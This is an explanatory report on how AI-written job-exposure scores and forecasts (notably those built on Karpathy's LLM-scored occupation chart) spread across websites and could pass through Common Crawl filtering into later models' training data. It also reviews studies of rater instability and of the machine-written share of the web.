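# Machine-generated forecasts about AI in the training data of later models

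## How a web page about AI becomes training data

Language models learn from very large collections of text, and the web is the largest source. Models also write a growing part of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. Some machine-written text is about AI. A *forecast page* is a web page that states when AI will reach some ability, or how likely some effect of AI is. If a model made the forecast and developers train a later model on the page, the later model can learn the earlier model's guess and repeat it in new pages.

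This possible feedback loop has five steps. A person or a model writes a page, a crawler copies it, a developer's filters keep it, a new model learns from it, and people publish that model's answers on new pages.

For example, AI Replacement Score's *Your AI Survival Report* for actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, rates the occupation 8.0 out of 10 for AI exposure, against an average of 5.3 for all occupations on the site. A timeline below the score forecasts that actuarial departments will be 40 to 60 percent smaller by the third year. Near the end, the report gives actuaries 12 to 18 months to choose between strategic work and a shrinking market for calculation. The site's home page, *47% of jobs face significant displacement by 2030*, gives a calendar year and sells reports of this kind for nine dollars per occupation. The actuary page is a *score page*, a forecast page whose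 main content is a number for AI risk or exposure. Sites usually have one score page per occupation.

### Writing the page

AI Replacement Score could give actuaries an 8.0 without anyone there studying the occupation. According to the site, its scores come from an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model graded occupations against a written rubric. Collab365, which runs a rival set of scores, publishes its procedure in more detail. A model rates each task within an occupation from 0 to 4 on several scales. These ratings are the model's opinion, but anyone can repeat the calculation that combines them. Whether the necessary knowledge exists in writing counts for 30 percent of a task's basic "capability" value. The formula then lowers the result for physical work, for tasks that need someone's review and for tasks that depend on personal trust.

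Once a site has its numbers, it can insert them into a *templated page*, a fixed text with slots for the job title, the score and the date. The use of a template is sometimes noticeable. 99helpers' *Is Actuaries Safe From AI?*, one of 341 occupation pages on that site, lists the importance of applied mathematicians among the factors that protect actuaries. AI CareerForge's *Will AI Replace Actuarys?* forms the plural by adding an "s" to the job title. Will AI Remove Your Job? (*Will AI replace Actuary?*), MEO Advisors (*Actuaries*) and AI Job Watch (*Will AI Replace Actuaries?*) also have pages on actuaries, and the seven sites do not agree.

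| Site | Score for actuaries | What stands beside the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Job Watch | 32/100 | An automation probability of 21% and a generative-AI exposure of 88 |
| AI CareerForge | 35/100 | 35% of tasks automatable by 2030 |
| Will AI Remove Your Job? | 45/100 | A horizon of 5–10 years |
| Collab365 | 48/100 | An uncertainty range of 42–54 |
| 99helpers | 5/10 | Scenarios from "5–10 years" to "20+ years" |
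| AI Replacement Score | 8.0/10 | Departments 40–60% smaller by year 3 |
| MEO Advisors | 87/100 | "Significant impact" in 1–3 years |

The scores vary partly because the sites measure different things and partly, apparently, because the scoring is loose. The actuary page at AI Replacement Score lists financial analysts at 9.0 for comparison, but Bom's guide on the same site, *25 Jobs Most at Risk from AI in 2026*, gives them 7.6.

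### Measurement, exposure score and forecast

Score pages mix three kinds of claim that need different evidence.

A *measurement* records what AI does now or what has already happened. For example, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that demand on online freelance platforms fell by about 30 percent for writing work and 20 percent for software work after generative AI tools appeared. Measurements tend to support modest conclusions. Kiran Tomlinson, a Microsoft researcher whose team studied which occupations overlap most with AI's uses, told Fortune that the results do not indicate that AI can fully perform any single occupation.

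An *exposure score* estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It does not predict job losses, since an occupation can change a great deal and still grow. Collab365's *Which jobs AI can already do most of* (2026) includes a warning about this above its rankings. AI Replacement Score has one in its list of common questions, a few screens below the headline about 47 percent of jobs.

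A *dated forecast* names an outcome and a time, so events can prove it wrong. An exposure score of 8.0 can't be tested this way, which makes it tempting to attach a date to it. Bom's guide does this with a key in which a score of 7 to 8 means "restructuring within 2-3 years" and 9 to 10 means disruption now. Bom gives no derivation for the key, which turns a statement about tasks into one about the labour market in 2028 or 2029.

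The actuary page contains all three kinds of claim. It presents AI's ability to build life tables in minutes as a current fact, gives an exposure score of 8.0, and forecasts that departments will shrink. It also lists a job outlook of plus 23 percent, the kind of figure that US labour statisticians project for ten years ahead. The two forecasts point in opposite directions, and the page reconciles them only with a remark that the profession is splitting into two tiers. A careful reader can tell these claims apart, but a model in training gets the same text with no note about which sentences rest on data.

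### From the web to an archive

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs one and gives away the resulting archive, which many training corpora are built from. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single two-week crawl collected 2.19 billion pages, with 660.5 million addresses new to the archive. A site therefore does not need to be old or famous to be included. Some site owners try to get their pages into the archive, and Common Crawl offers them a free guide to staying visible in the crawl used to train AI models.

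Large developers use Common Crawl's archive and also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure under EU law for Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl and the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, which gathered pages from March 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl among the training data for GPT-6 Astra.

The actuary page is too recent for Claude Fable 5 to have learned from it, though Claude Opus 5 could have. The page uses scores from Karpathy's analysis, which appeared in March 2026, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5's training data.

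Outsiders can say only that a model may have been trained on a particular page. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that developers using the EU's template need to summarise only the top 10 percent of scraped domains by size of content, and a small score site is unlikely to be among them. Anthropic's own summary describes types of site (reference works, technical documentation, mathematics) but names no individual site. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the Dublin research group AIAL, lists GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6 among the models that the group believes require a summary but for which it could find none.

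### From an archive to a corpus

A crawl archive is too dirty to train on directly. Commercial developers seldom describe in detail how they clean it. Anthropic, for example, mentions "deduplication and classification" among its methods for Claude Fable 5. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its whole procedure, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The web data for Olmo 3 ends in December 2024, so it does not include the actuary page, but a page of that kind would go through the same steps.

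The first step is *text extraction*, in which software removes a page's menus, code and layout and keeps the text. The actuary page becomes a series of short lines in which "8.0" follows the job title and "5.3" follows "Global average".

*Filtering* then removes whole documents using simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, these rules reduced the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

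*Deduplication* removes pages that repeat, or nearly repeat, other pages in the corpus. Exact copies made up two thirds of the remaining pages, and removing them brought the count to 12.8 billion. The next step grouped near-copies into clusters and kept only the most recently crawled version from each, which left 9.8 billion pages. A last pass cut long passages that recur in many documents, such as page footers, and left 9.7 billion.

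*Corpus mixing* sets how much of each source goes into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and graded them with a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores pages so that developers can drop the low-scoring ones. They then trained many tiny models on different blends to find proportions that worked well. The highest-scoring pages can appear up to seven times in the final mix. Common Crawl supplied 76.1 percent of the 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

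Many developers skip most of this work and use a corpus that another group has already prepared. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web. Its developers relied on the filters of the groups that had released the data, and did not check for overlap between their two main web sources. A forecast page that passes one group's filters can therefore reach every model trained on that group's corpus.

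### Synthetic text on purpose and by accident

Developers also deliberately add machine-written text to training data, and this is now routine. They have a model produce worked solutions, questions with answers or rewritten web pages, because ordinary pages contain little explicit reasoning and few examples of following instructions. Olmo 3, for example, had a *midtraining* stage, a shorter run on selected data after the main one. About 57.5 billion of that stage's 100 billion tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic.

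People who deliberately generate synthetic training text can decide what goes into it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, in which 20 percent of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The paper argues that without these, a model learns that every question has a confident answer. Score sites do nearly the opposite, giving a number for each of several hundred occupations.

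Web crawls incidentally collect unlabelled machine-written text. The EU form that Anthropic filled in has a heading for synthetic data, but it covers only data "created by the provider or on their behalf". If ClaudeBot collects a model's forecast from a third party's website, the page counts as crawled web content, and figures for the synthetic share of a training mix do not include it. The worry about feedback from forecast pages concerns this unlabelled text.

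### Learning and echo

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual tokens slightly more probable. If the actuary page is in the batch, "8.0" becomes slightly more likely after words about actuaries and AI. One page among billions will rarely have a detectable effect, but many pages with the same content might.

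Deduplication gives less protection here than it seems to. *It's All Training* cites earlier work that found models memorise rewritten text better than literal repeats, so its own corpus includes about a hundred differently worded exercises for each Wikipedia passage. Twenty sites that each report the same borrowed score in their own words would be rather similar as training data, and a filter for near-copies probably wouldn't remove them. However, this is an inference from text written for training, which is much cleaner and more concentrated than text that becomes training data by accident.

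*Post-training* comes next and shapes how the model answers and behaves. Developers show the model sample answers, train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and reward it for success on tasks.

A model's forecast can become training data for a later model when someone posts it online. The page "Will AI Remove Your Job?" states that an AI produced its score of 45 out of 100, so model-generated numbers do appear on public pages. Nobody has shown that score pages in the model's training data influenced this score.

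### Other routes to the same answer

If an assistant tells a user that actuaries score eight out of ten for AI exposure, it may have found the page by live web search seconds earlier rather than learned the score in training. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search, while an agent called ChatGPT-User opens pages at a user's request. OpenAI says that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, a single visit may serve both purposes, so site owners cannot always tell from their logs which purpose a visit served. Developers can also put facts in the model's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, which include news from after the end of its training data and tell it to check for anything newer when it can search.

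Web pages can also reach a model through post-training. A developer that trains on conversations may add new forecasts. Anthropic's summary lists chats from users who allow it among the sources for Claude Opus 5, and some of those users presumably paste in articles about their jobs. A developer that rewards cautious answers about the future may also teach a model to hedge the forecasts it learned in pretraining.

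A model's answer alone is therefore weak evidence about pretraining. A model's *stated belief* is what it replies when asked. The term leaves open what the model holds internally and where it came from. A clean test would compare two models whose corpora differ only in the forecast pages, with search switched off and answers collected both before and after post-training. Outsiders cannot run that test on commercial models, but they can run part of it on Olmo 3, because its developers released the model after each stage of training.

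### Which way the loop could push

Sensational pages could push models' stated beliefs about AI upwards, and a site that sells survival plans has a commercial reason to alarm its readers. Outdated pages could push those beliefs down. The web text in Olmo 3 was almost a year old when the model came out, and a model that learns mostly from descriptions of older systems may underrate current ones. The actuary page is alarming, and it is also outdated because its example of a capable model is GPT-4. Models could also converge on one figure, right or wrong, if many pages repeat it, but that would require a source that many sites copy. For actuaries, the scores run from 32 to 87 on a common scale, which looks more like noise than convergence.

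The spread of Karpathy's scores is evidence about the first link, writing, and about how one model's output multiplies across sites. Surveys of Common Crawl address the second link, crawling, by counting the machine-written pages collected, and tests of corpus filters help show which of those pages are kept. Researchers have studied learning by planting beliefs in models with synthetic documents and, in one experiment, by training models on text about AI misbehaviour. A survey of 241 models on existential risk records their stated beliefs but doesn't trace where those beliefs came from. Studies of repeated training connect learning to echo by training models on the output of earlier ones, mostly on subjects other than AI. Detectors of machine-written sites and filters by date, source, label or topic are meant to break the loop between the crawl and the corpus. No study has yet followed a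 forecast about AI through all five links.

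## Karpathy's job-exposure scores and the pages built on them

The "global average" of 5.3 on AI Replacement Score was originally the mean for 342 American occupations. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, put an interactive chart of the US job market online. The current version, called *US Job Market Visualizer*, shows each occupation as a rectangle whose area represents the number of people who work in it. Viewers can colour the rectangles by projected growth, pay, education or "AI exposure". The first three use official figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the AI exposure scores were produced by a language model.

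According to the notes that accompany Karpathy's code, a script downloads the page for each occupation from the Bureau's careers handbook, other scripts convert the pages to plain text, and another sends each text to Gemini Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, with a fixed prompt. The model returns a score from 0 to 10 and a short rationale. The procedure includes no human check of the scores, and the model gets no data on what AI systems can do or how workers use them. Another file collects all the scores, averages and rationales so that users can paste them into a language model and ask questions. It also makes it easy to have a model write an article about the scores.

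### What the prompt asks for

Karpathy prompted Gemini Flash to score how much AI will reshape each occupation, counting both tasks that AI takes over and productivity gains that leave fewer workers needed. Under the prompt's rule for digital work, a job that can be done entirely on a computer in a home office has "inherently high (7+)" exposure, even if current AI can't fully do it. The stated reason is that "the trajectory is steep and the ceiling is very high". Jobs that need physical presence have a natural barrier and score lower.

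The instructions already contained a forecast about AI progress and the main pattern of the results. Any model that followed them would score an office job higher than a roofer's, so the high scores for desk work are weak evidence that Gemini Flash inferred anything about it.

The prompt narrows the choice further by naming 22 jobs and the bands they belong in. For example, it puts roofers and commercial divers at 0–1, electricians and dental hygienists at 2–3, registered nurses and police officers at 4–5, teachers and accountants at 6–7, software developers and paralegals at 8–9, and data entry clerks and telemarketers at 10. The model's scores didn't always stay within these bands. Accountants got an 8, according to *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?*, a review of the chart by the Indian think tank CSEP.

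The model must answer with a JSON object, a block of text that software can read. It contains a score, followed by a rationale of two or three sentences. Language models write from beginning to end, so unless the model reasons before it answers, it gives the score first and then justifies it. There is no field for uncertainty, so a guess about an obscure occupation looks the same as a confident rating.

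### Withdrawal and return

Many people online read the chart as a forecast of doom for white-collar workers, and Karpathy took it down on the Sunday after its release. He explained that it was a two-hour Saturday project and that people had "wildly misinterpreted" it (quoted in Ma, 2026, *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis of the U.S. labor market*). In a follow-up, he added that the model had scored how digital each job is, which "has no bearing on what actually happens to these occupations" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Cofounder Deletes Controversial Analysis of Which Jobs Are Getting Steam Engined*).

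That is narrower than the prompt, which tells the model to consider whether fewer workers will be needed and describes occupations at 8–9 as facing "major restructuring". This wording partly supports reading the scores as statements about the future of jobs, as some readers did.

Karpathy later restored the chart, and the current page has prominent warnings. He calls the scores "rough LLM estimates, not rigorous predictions" and writes that a high score does not predict that a job will disappear. The scores also do not account for regulation, preferences for human workers, demand that high prices now suppress, or how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper.

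Some of these warnings were probably missing at first. A copy by the GitHub user dnet5, *AI Exposure of the US Job Market*, appears to preserve the original notes. Those notes have no list of things the score does not mean, and their colour scale runs from green for "safe" to red for "exposed". A site that copied the project on its first weekend may therefore have had fewer warnings to include.

### The original and a derived site

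AI Replacement Score credits Karpathy's project for its numbers, so the two can be compared directly.

| | Karpathy | AI Replacement Score |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 342 | "500+" |
| Place | United States | The same score in New York, London and Tokyo |
| Meaning of 5.3 | Mean of the 342 US occupations | "Global average" |
| Status of the scores | "Rough LLM estimates" | "Research-backed" |
| Does a high score mean the job will go? | No | No, in the list of common questions |
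| Demand for software | "Could easily grow" | "Keeps growing" |
| Factors the score omits | Four, by name | None on the home page |
| Date | None | 47% of jobs by 2030 |

The most important caveat was kept, but most of the reasons for it were dropped. Without the list of factors the scores leave out, only the example of software developers shows why an occupation with a score of 9 might grow, and there something Karpathy described as possible is stated as fact.

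The "global average" is wrong in two ways. It counts each of the 342 occupations equally, regardless of how many people work in it (Ma gives the employment-weighted average as 4.9). It also uses no data from outside the United States. The site's argument that an accountant faces the same disruption everywhere might justify using one score for accountants in every country, but a country's average depends on how many accountants and farmers it has.

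Neither the site nor Karpathy's notes explain how 342 became "500+". Bom's guide on the same site, *Will AI Replace Your Job?*, gives the correct figure of 342 but describes the conclusion of Karpathy's analysis as "consistent with our methodology", which makes the source of the site's scores look like independent support for them. Bom also writes that the site rated occupations on "12 task dimensions", although Karpathy's model gave each occupation a single number. The guide would give a reader, or a model in training, the impression that two studies agree, although the home page describes only one.

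The site's home page also presents 42 percent first as a share of jobs and then, a line later, as a share of occupations. It is probably meant as a share of jobs, because Bom's guide puts the number at 59.9 million workers, which is 42 percent of the 143 million jobs on the chart. CSEP counted 38.1 percent of occupations and 34.3 percent of employment at a score of 7 or more. The site's figures and CSEP's may come from different versions of the table.

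### Where the 47 percent could come from

None of those counts gives 47 percent, and the site gives no source for its headline. The figure matches a well-known estimate from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They and other machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations, counting those above 70 percent as high risk.

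Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of the share of jobs that could technically be automated over perhaps a decade or two, not a prediction that those jobs would disappear. Two decades from 2013 end in 2033, so a writer who remembered the figure and wanted a round year could easily have arrived at "by 2030". The page is therefore probably repeating their figure, but nothing on it confirms this. For comparison, the research firm Forrester has a forecast for the same year titled *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*.

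Other sites use Frey and Osborne openly. AIJobWatch's *47 Million American Jobs at High Risk from AI* lists their study among its sources and adjusts the risk for generative AI. Its 47 is a count in millions, so the resemblance to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent may be a coincidence. The arithmetic is also poor. The page puts 45.8 million jobs in occupations with a risk score above 60 and calls this 14.9 percent of the workforce, which would require 307 million workers. A table in the site's companion article, *47 Million Jobs at Risk*, adds up to about 158 million jobs, of which only 31.4 million score above 60. The article reaches 47 million by counting every job that scores 41 or higher, and it gives the timeframe as "within the next decade".

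### How one table becomes many pages

A site with a table of scores can generate a page for each row with almost no extra work. AIJobWatch lists 925 occupations and 393 metropolitan areas. One page per occupation and one per area would make 1,318 pages, and one for every combination of occupation and area would make more than 363,000.

One reason to build pages on these scores is search traffic. AI Replacement Score's *AI Displacement Blog* has about 50 articles, each listed with phrases people might search for. The phrases for the article on nurses include "will AI replace nurses" and "nursing AI risk", and those for an article on Karpathy's chart include "Karpathy job risk". Can Robots Take My Job's *How Exposed Is Your Job to AI?* reports the same scores and opens by telling visitors that they have just googled their job title.

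A page's numbers can differ from the source and from the rest of the site. Nurses score 2 and teachers 4 on the blog, but on the home page nurses score 4–5 and teachers 6–7. Cybersecurity analysts get a 4, although they work at computers and Karpathy's rule would put most of them at 7 or higher.

Several kinds of business can make money from the visitors. AI Replacement Score sells its reports for nine dollars. Kickresume's *Will AI Take My Job?* scores 756 occupations and belongs to a company that makes résumé software. TripleTen, a training company, has a calculator called *Will AI take my job?* on its site. An alarming score could help sell all of these products, but not every score is a guess. Kickresume starts from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude and adjusts the result by up to 25 percent.

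Dates are common because "when" is a more urgent question than "how much". The *AI Job Risk Database*, a public table of 102 occupations, gives data entry clerks a 96 percent risk and a timeline of two to three years. Its introduction sends readers to a calculator for a personal report. oliphantdigital's *The AI Job Replacement Timeline* openly publishes dated forecasts from several language models and lets users switch between them for more than 50 careers. *How Long Until AI Takes Your Job?*, a press release on the site of the local broadcaster WBOC, describes a tool that sets the score, date, region and citations first, then has a "narrative layer" write the prose around them.

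For most of these sites, there is no evidence of who or what wrote the text, but Noqta's *Karpathy Releases Interactive AI Job Exposure Map Scoring 342 U.S. Occupations* carries the byline "AI Bot". It describes a score of 10 as "fully replaceable", a phrase Karpathy never used, and presents 5.3 as the average for all US jobs, when it is the average for all occupations. gentic.news' *Andrej Karpathy's Deleted Tool* is labeled "AI-Generated" and is more careful than much of the genre. It notes that the total of $3.7 trillion in exposed wages is of little use without a time horizon, and recommends treating the results as a conversation starter. kchen023 copied the project responsibly in *US Job Market Visualizer*, adding a second set of scores for exposure to robots and keeping Karpathy's disclaimer.

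Scores for a single occupation vary a lot between sites, but the summary statistics from Karpathy's chart (5.3, 42 percent, 59.9 million and 3.7 trillion dollars) recur nearly unchanged across these pages.

### Would another model give the same scores?

Researchers have tested this on a more careful method than Karpathy's, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) and most later work on exposure uses. They split occupations into tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, and asked whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task is labeled E1 if the model alone could, E2 if it would need additional software, and E0 if it could not. These labels usually count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Both people and GPT-4 assigned labels.

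Caveats about these scores disappear in policy analysis as well as on careless websites. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the scores moved into policy analysis, often without the limits that Eloundou's team had stated. The scores describe a 2023 model and an American list of tasks, yet researchers have applied them to Denmark and the United Kingdom.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same tasks and rubric to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. When the economists linked the scores to county employment data, one model's scores were associated with a significant loss of jobs and another's with an insignificant gain. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 had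 rated economists 10 percent exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. Claude also rated supervising people as highly exposed in many jobs where Gemini rated it very low, so the models seem to have interpreted the question differently.

Even this result lost precision in later accounts. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes the range from 14 to 51 percent as the share of the average job's tasks, which fits the paper. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes the same range as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". For high-risk occupations, Northwestern gives a different range, 3 to 51 percent.

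A single model can also give different labels to the same task. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the labels of more than 20 percent of 18,796 occupation-task pairs. When they gave the models relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with facts about each workplace, the same increase changed fewer than 1.6 percent of labels.

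Stable labels can still be wrong, since a model misled by a promotional news story may give the same wrong label every time. Mouchel's team has some evidence that the labels are also better. Where the two methods disagreed, human annotators and model judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72 percent of cases. The team's later paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), claims a more modest gain. Across seven models, added context changed the overall level of exposure more than the ranking of tasks. The number of exposed workers depended most on how much credit a task gets for software that nobody has built yet. Eloundou's rubric sets this credit at one half, and no data can show whether that is right.

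### Why some newer raters agree

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports far more agreement between models. Its occupation scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash correlate at 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and at 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3. Newer models may be better raters, but several differences in method would raise the correlations even if they were not.

The researchers instead asked whether developers could train an AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. The models first classified each task by whether it needs a physical body. Those that do, 43.9 percent of tasks, received a zero. The models' classifications matched for 93.6 to 95.3 percent of tasks, which is unsurprising because work such as dishwashing and stonemasonry clearly needs a body. The remaining tasks got eight ratings from 1 to 10,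 which the researchers averaged within each task and then across each occupation. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement on single ratings. For individual tasks, the correlations were already lower than for occupations, between 0.868 and 0.898.

A correlation also doesn't show whether one model's scores are higher overall than another's. If one model gave every job 20 points more than another, their scores would still correlate perfectly. Yin's team counted matching labels and compared averages, which reveals such differences.

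In the same paper, the new index correlates at 0.912 with Eloundou's GPT-4 scores across all tasks, but at only 0.379 among tasks that don't need a body. The overall match comes mostly from both indices giving manual work low scores. Their scores for office work, the subject of most of the public argument, are much less similar. Karpathy's digital-work rule also separates manual from digital work, so his chart could broadly match the economic literature, as CSEP finds, without matching it closely on office work.

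In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) compared the levels and rankings of scores from nine models, which rated 44 work activities in 25 groups of British occupations. The models' rankings correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. Rerunning a model hardly changed its ranking. This is compatible with the unstable labels in Mouchel's test, because labels near a threshold can change without moving an occupation far in the ranking. Switching to another version from the same company changed the results as much as switching companies.

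Scores like Karpathy's can still reasonably be defended as a ranking. CSEP calls the chart a transparent and intuitive first pass, and anyone can read the prompt, change it and run it again, which is more than most score pages offer. Yin also thinks exposure scores are useful if researchers publish the range across methods, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* takes a similar view. But this defence covers claims such as "paralegals are more exposed than plumbers", and gives little support to scoring a job 8 rather than 6 or to figures such as "42 percent of jobs", because those depend on the scores themselves, not just their order.

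### What agreement between models can show

Henseke and colleagues split a rating into four parts:

$$G_c(r) = G_c^{*} + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c(r)$ is the rating that model $r$ gives to case $c$, and $G_c^{*}$ is the true exposure. The term $u_c(r)$ is noise, $\delta_c(r)$ is a bias of that model or its family, and $b_c$ is a bias that all the models share. Averaging over more models reduces the noise and the individual biases, but not $b_c$. A high correlation between raters doesn't reveal $b_c$ either, because models that all overrate office work by the same amount will still agree with each other.

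Shared training text could produce such a bias. Eloundou's scores have been public and written about since 2023, so newer models may have learned which occupations are supposed to be exposed. The Financial Times reports that Yin attributes newer models' higher ratings partly to what they learned about AI's abilities from their training data. That could make them better informed or merely more exposed to hype. Models could also agree simply because they all recognise desk work, without knowing much about AI's effect on it. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) finds that two of the most cited indices, including Eloundou's, largely measure how cognitive a job is.

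The usual outside check on exposure scores is data on how people use AI. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that such data partly reflect who uses a given platform. Changing only the platform changed their estimate of the effect on employment by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business data from one company pointed in opposite directions. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by Mouchel's team, describes a further problem with Anthropic's measure, which counts a task as used only if Eloundou's scores had already rated it at 0.5 or higher. The Financial Times notes that GPT-4's ratings match real-world usage best. If the usage data were Anthropic's, some of that match was built in, because GPT-4's labels had partly determined which tasks could count.

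None of these studies varied the raters' training data, so they cannot separate knowledge of AI from familiarity with earlier scores. The problem may grow because Karpathy's 342 scores and rationales are now in a single public file that any crawler can collect.

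## How much of Common Crawl is machine-written

Common Crawl does not record who or what wrote a page, so researchers estimate the machine-written share with a *detector*, software that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Recent estimates vary from 10 to 50 percent, mostly because some researchers measured everything in a crawl and others measured only new pages, which show how the share is likely to change in later crawls.

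In the largest of these studies, Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 23.6 percent for August 2026, including pages that a model only edited.

### Sampling five million pages

The team used all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. A plain random sample would contain few pages from the web's best-connected sites, so they first ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a site highly when other high-scoring sites link to it. They divided the ranking into six tiers, sampled up to 20,000 domains per crawl across the tiers, and picked pages at random within each domain. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the team took all of them. The bottom tier includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

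The sample contained 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. The team weighted each kind of page by how common it is in the whole crawl, so that the estimates would apply to the crawl and not just the sample.

The count includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. About 58 percent of the pages in the archive meet this threshold, and the rest are mostly menus, login screens and other pages with little to read. The 23.6 percent is therefore a share of the longer pages, which suits a question about training data because developers also extract the main text and drop very short pages.

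### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some machine-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. The main detector in the study, Open Pangram, is a free model from the detection company Pangram. Its *sensitivity*, the share of fully machine-written English texts it caught, was about 72.5 percent on test collections it had not trained on.

To find Open Pangram's false positive rate, the team ran it on 30 crawls from before 2022. Hardly anyone published text from language models then, so almost every flag on those pages is a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that mix English with another language. As a check, the team gave 20,100 of the old pages to Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged two.

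Suppose a crawl has 1,000 English pages, of which a model wrote 200. At these error rates, the detector catches 145 of the 200 and wrongly flags 36 of the other 800, which makes 181 flags. Someone who knows only the number of flags and the two error rates can work backwards:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{0.181 - 0.045}{0.725 - 0.045} = 0.20$$

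The raw count is slightly too low here, but the detector would still flag 45 pages if none were machine-written. False positives and missed pages cancel out when the true share is about 14 percent. The raw count is too high below that share and too low above it, so an uncorrected series would understate the rise of machine-written text.

Visokay's team used a more elaborate version of this calculation, so the example won't reproduce their totals. Their false positive rates vary with a page's language, length, domain type and position in the link network. The team also allowed both error rates to change once after 2021, because newer language models write differently from older ones and the web has changed too.

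The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. The team fitted 15 versions of the model that kept it and let the share change over time, and these gave 22.3 to 24.2 percent for August 2026. A version with fixed error rates gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. When the team let the false positive rate drift gradually instead, in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. The team could not tell from the data which kind of change was right. The official margin of 22.9 to 24.4 percent does not include this uncertainty.

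The estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, did barely better than chance on real web pages. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Judging by the accuracy index in the paper's appendix, the fitted model seems to assume that Open Pangram detects over 90 percent of machine-written English pages. If the true rate is closer to the test result of 72.5 percent, the real share of machine-written pages is higher than 23.6 percent.

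### Where the machine-written pages are

The share barely moved before February 2023. It then rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. Working backwards from these rates gives an estimate that about 11 percent of eligible pages contained AI text in January 2025. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, so it started with much less machine-written text than a corpus that includes this summer's crawls.

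The estimated machine-written share is 32.8 percent for English-only pages and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. The second figure is uncertain, because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of machine-written text in the non-English tests, and those texts came from 2023 models. Across the 15 versions of the model, the non-English share ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent, and the English share was clearly higher in all of them.

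Commercial sites also have more AI text than the sites of public institutions. The share is 29.5 percent on .com domains, 14.6 percent on .org, and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. This is only partly because .com pages are more often in English. When the team gave every type of domain the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, the share was still 26.4 percent on .com, compared with 7.5 percent on .gov.

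In the most central tier of the link network, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the least central. The two outermost tiers hold about 70 percent of eligible pages and account for 79 percent of the increase since December 2021. The share is also higher for longer pages, at 30.2 percent for those of 300 words or more and 15.2 percent for those under 150.

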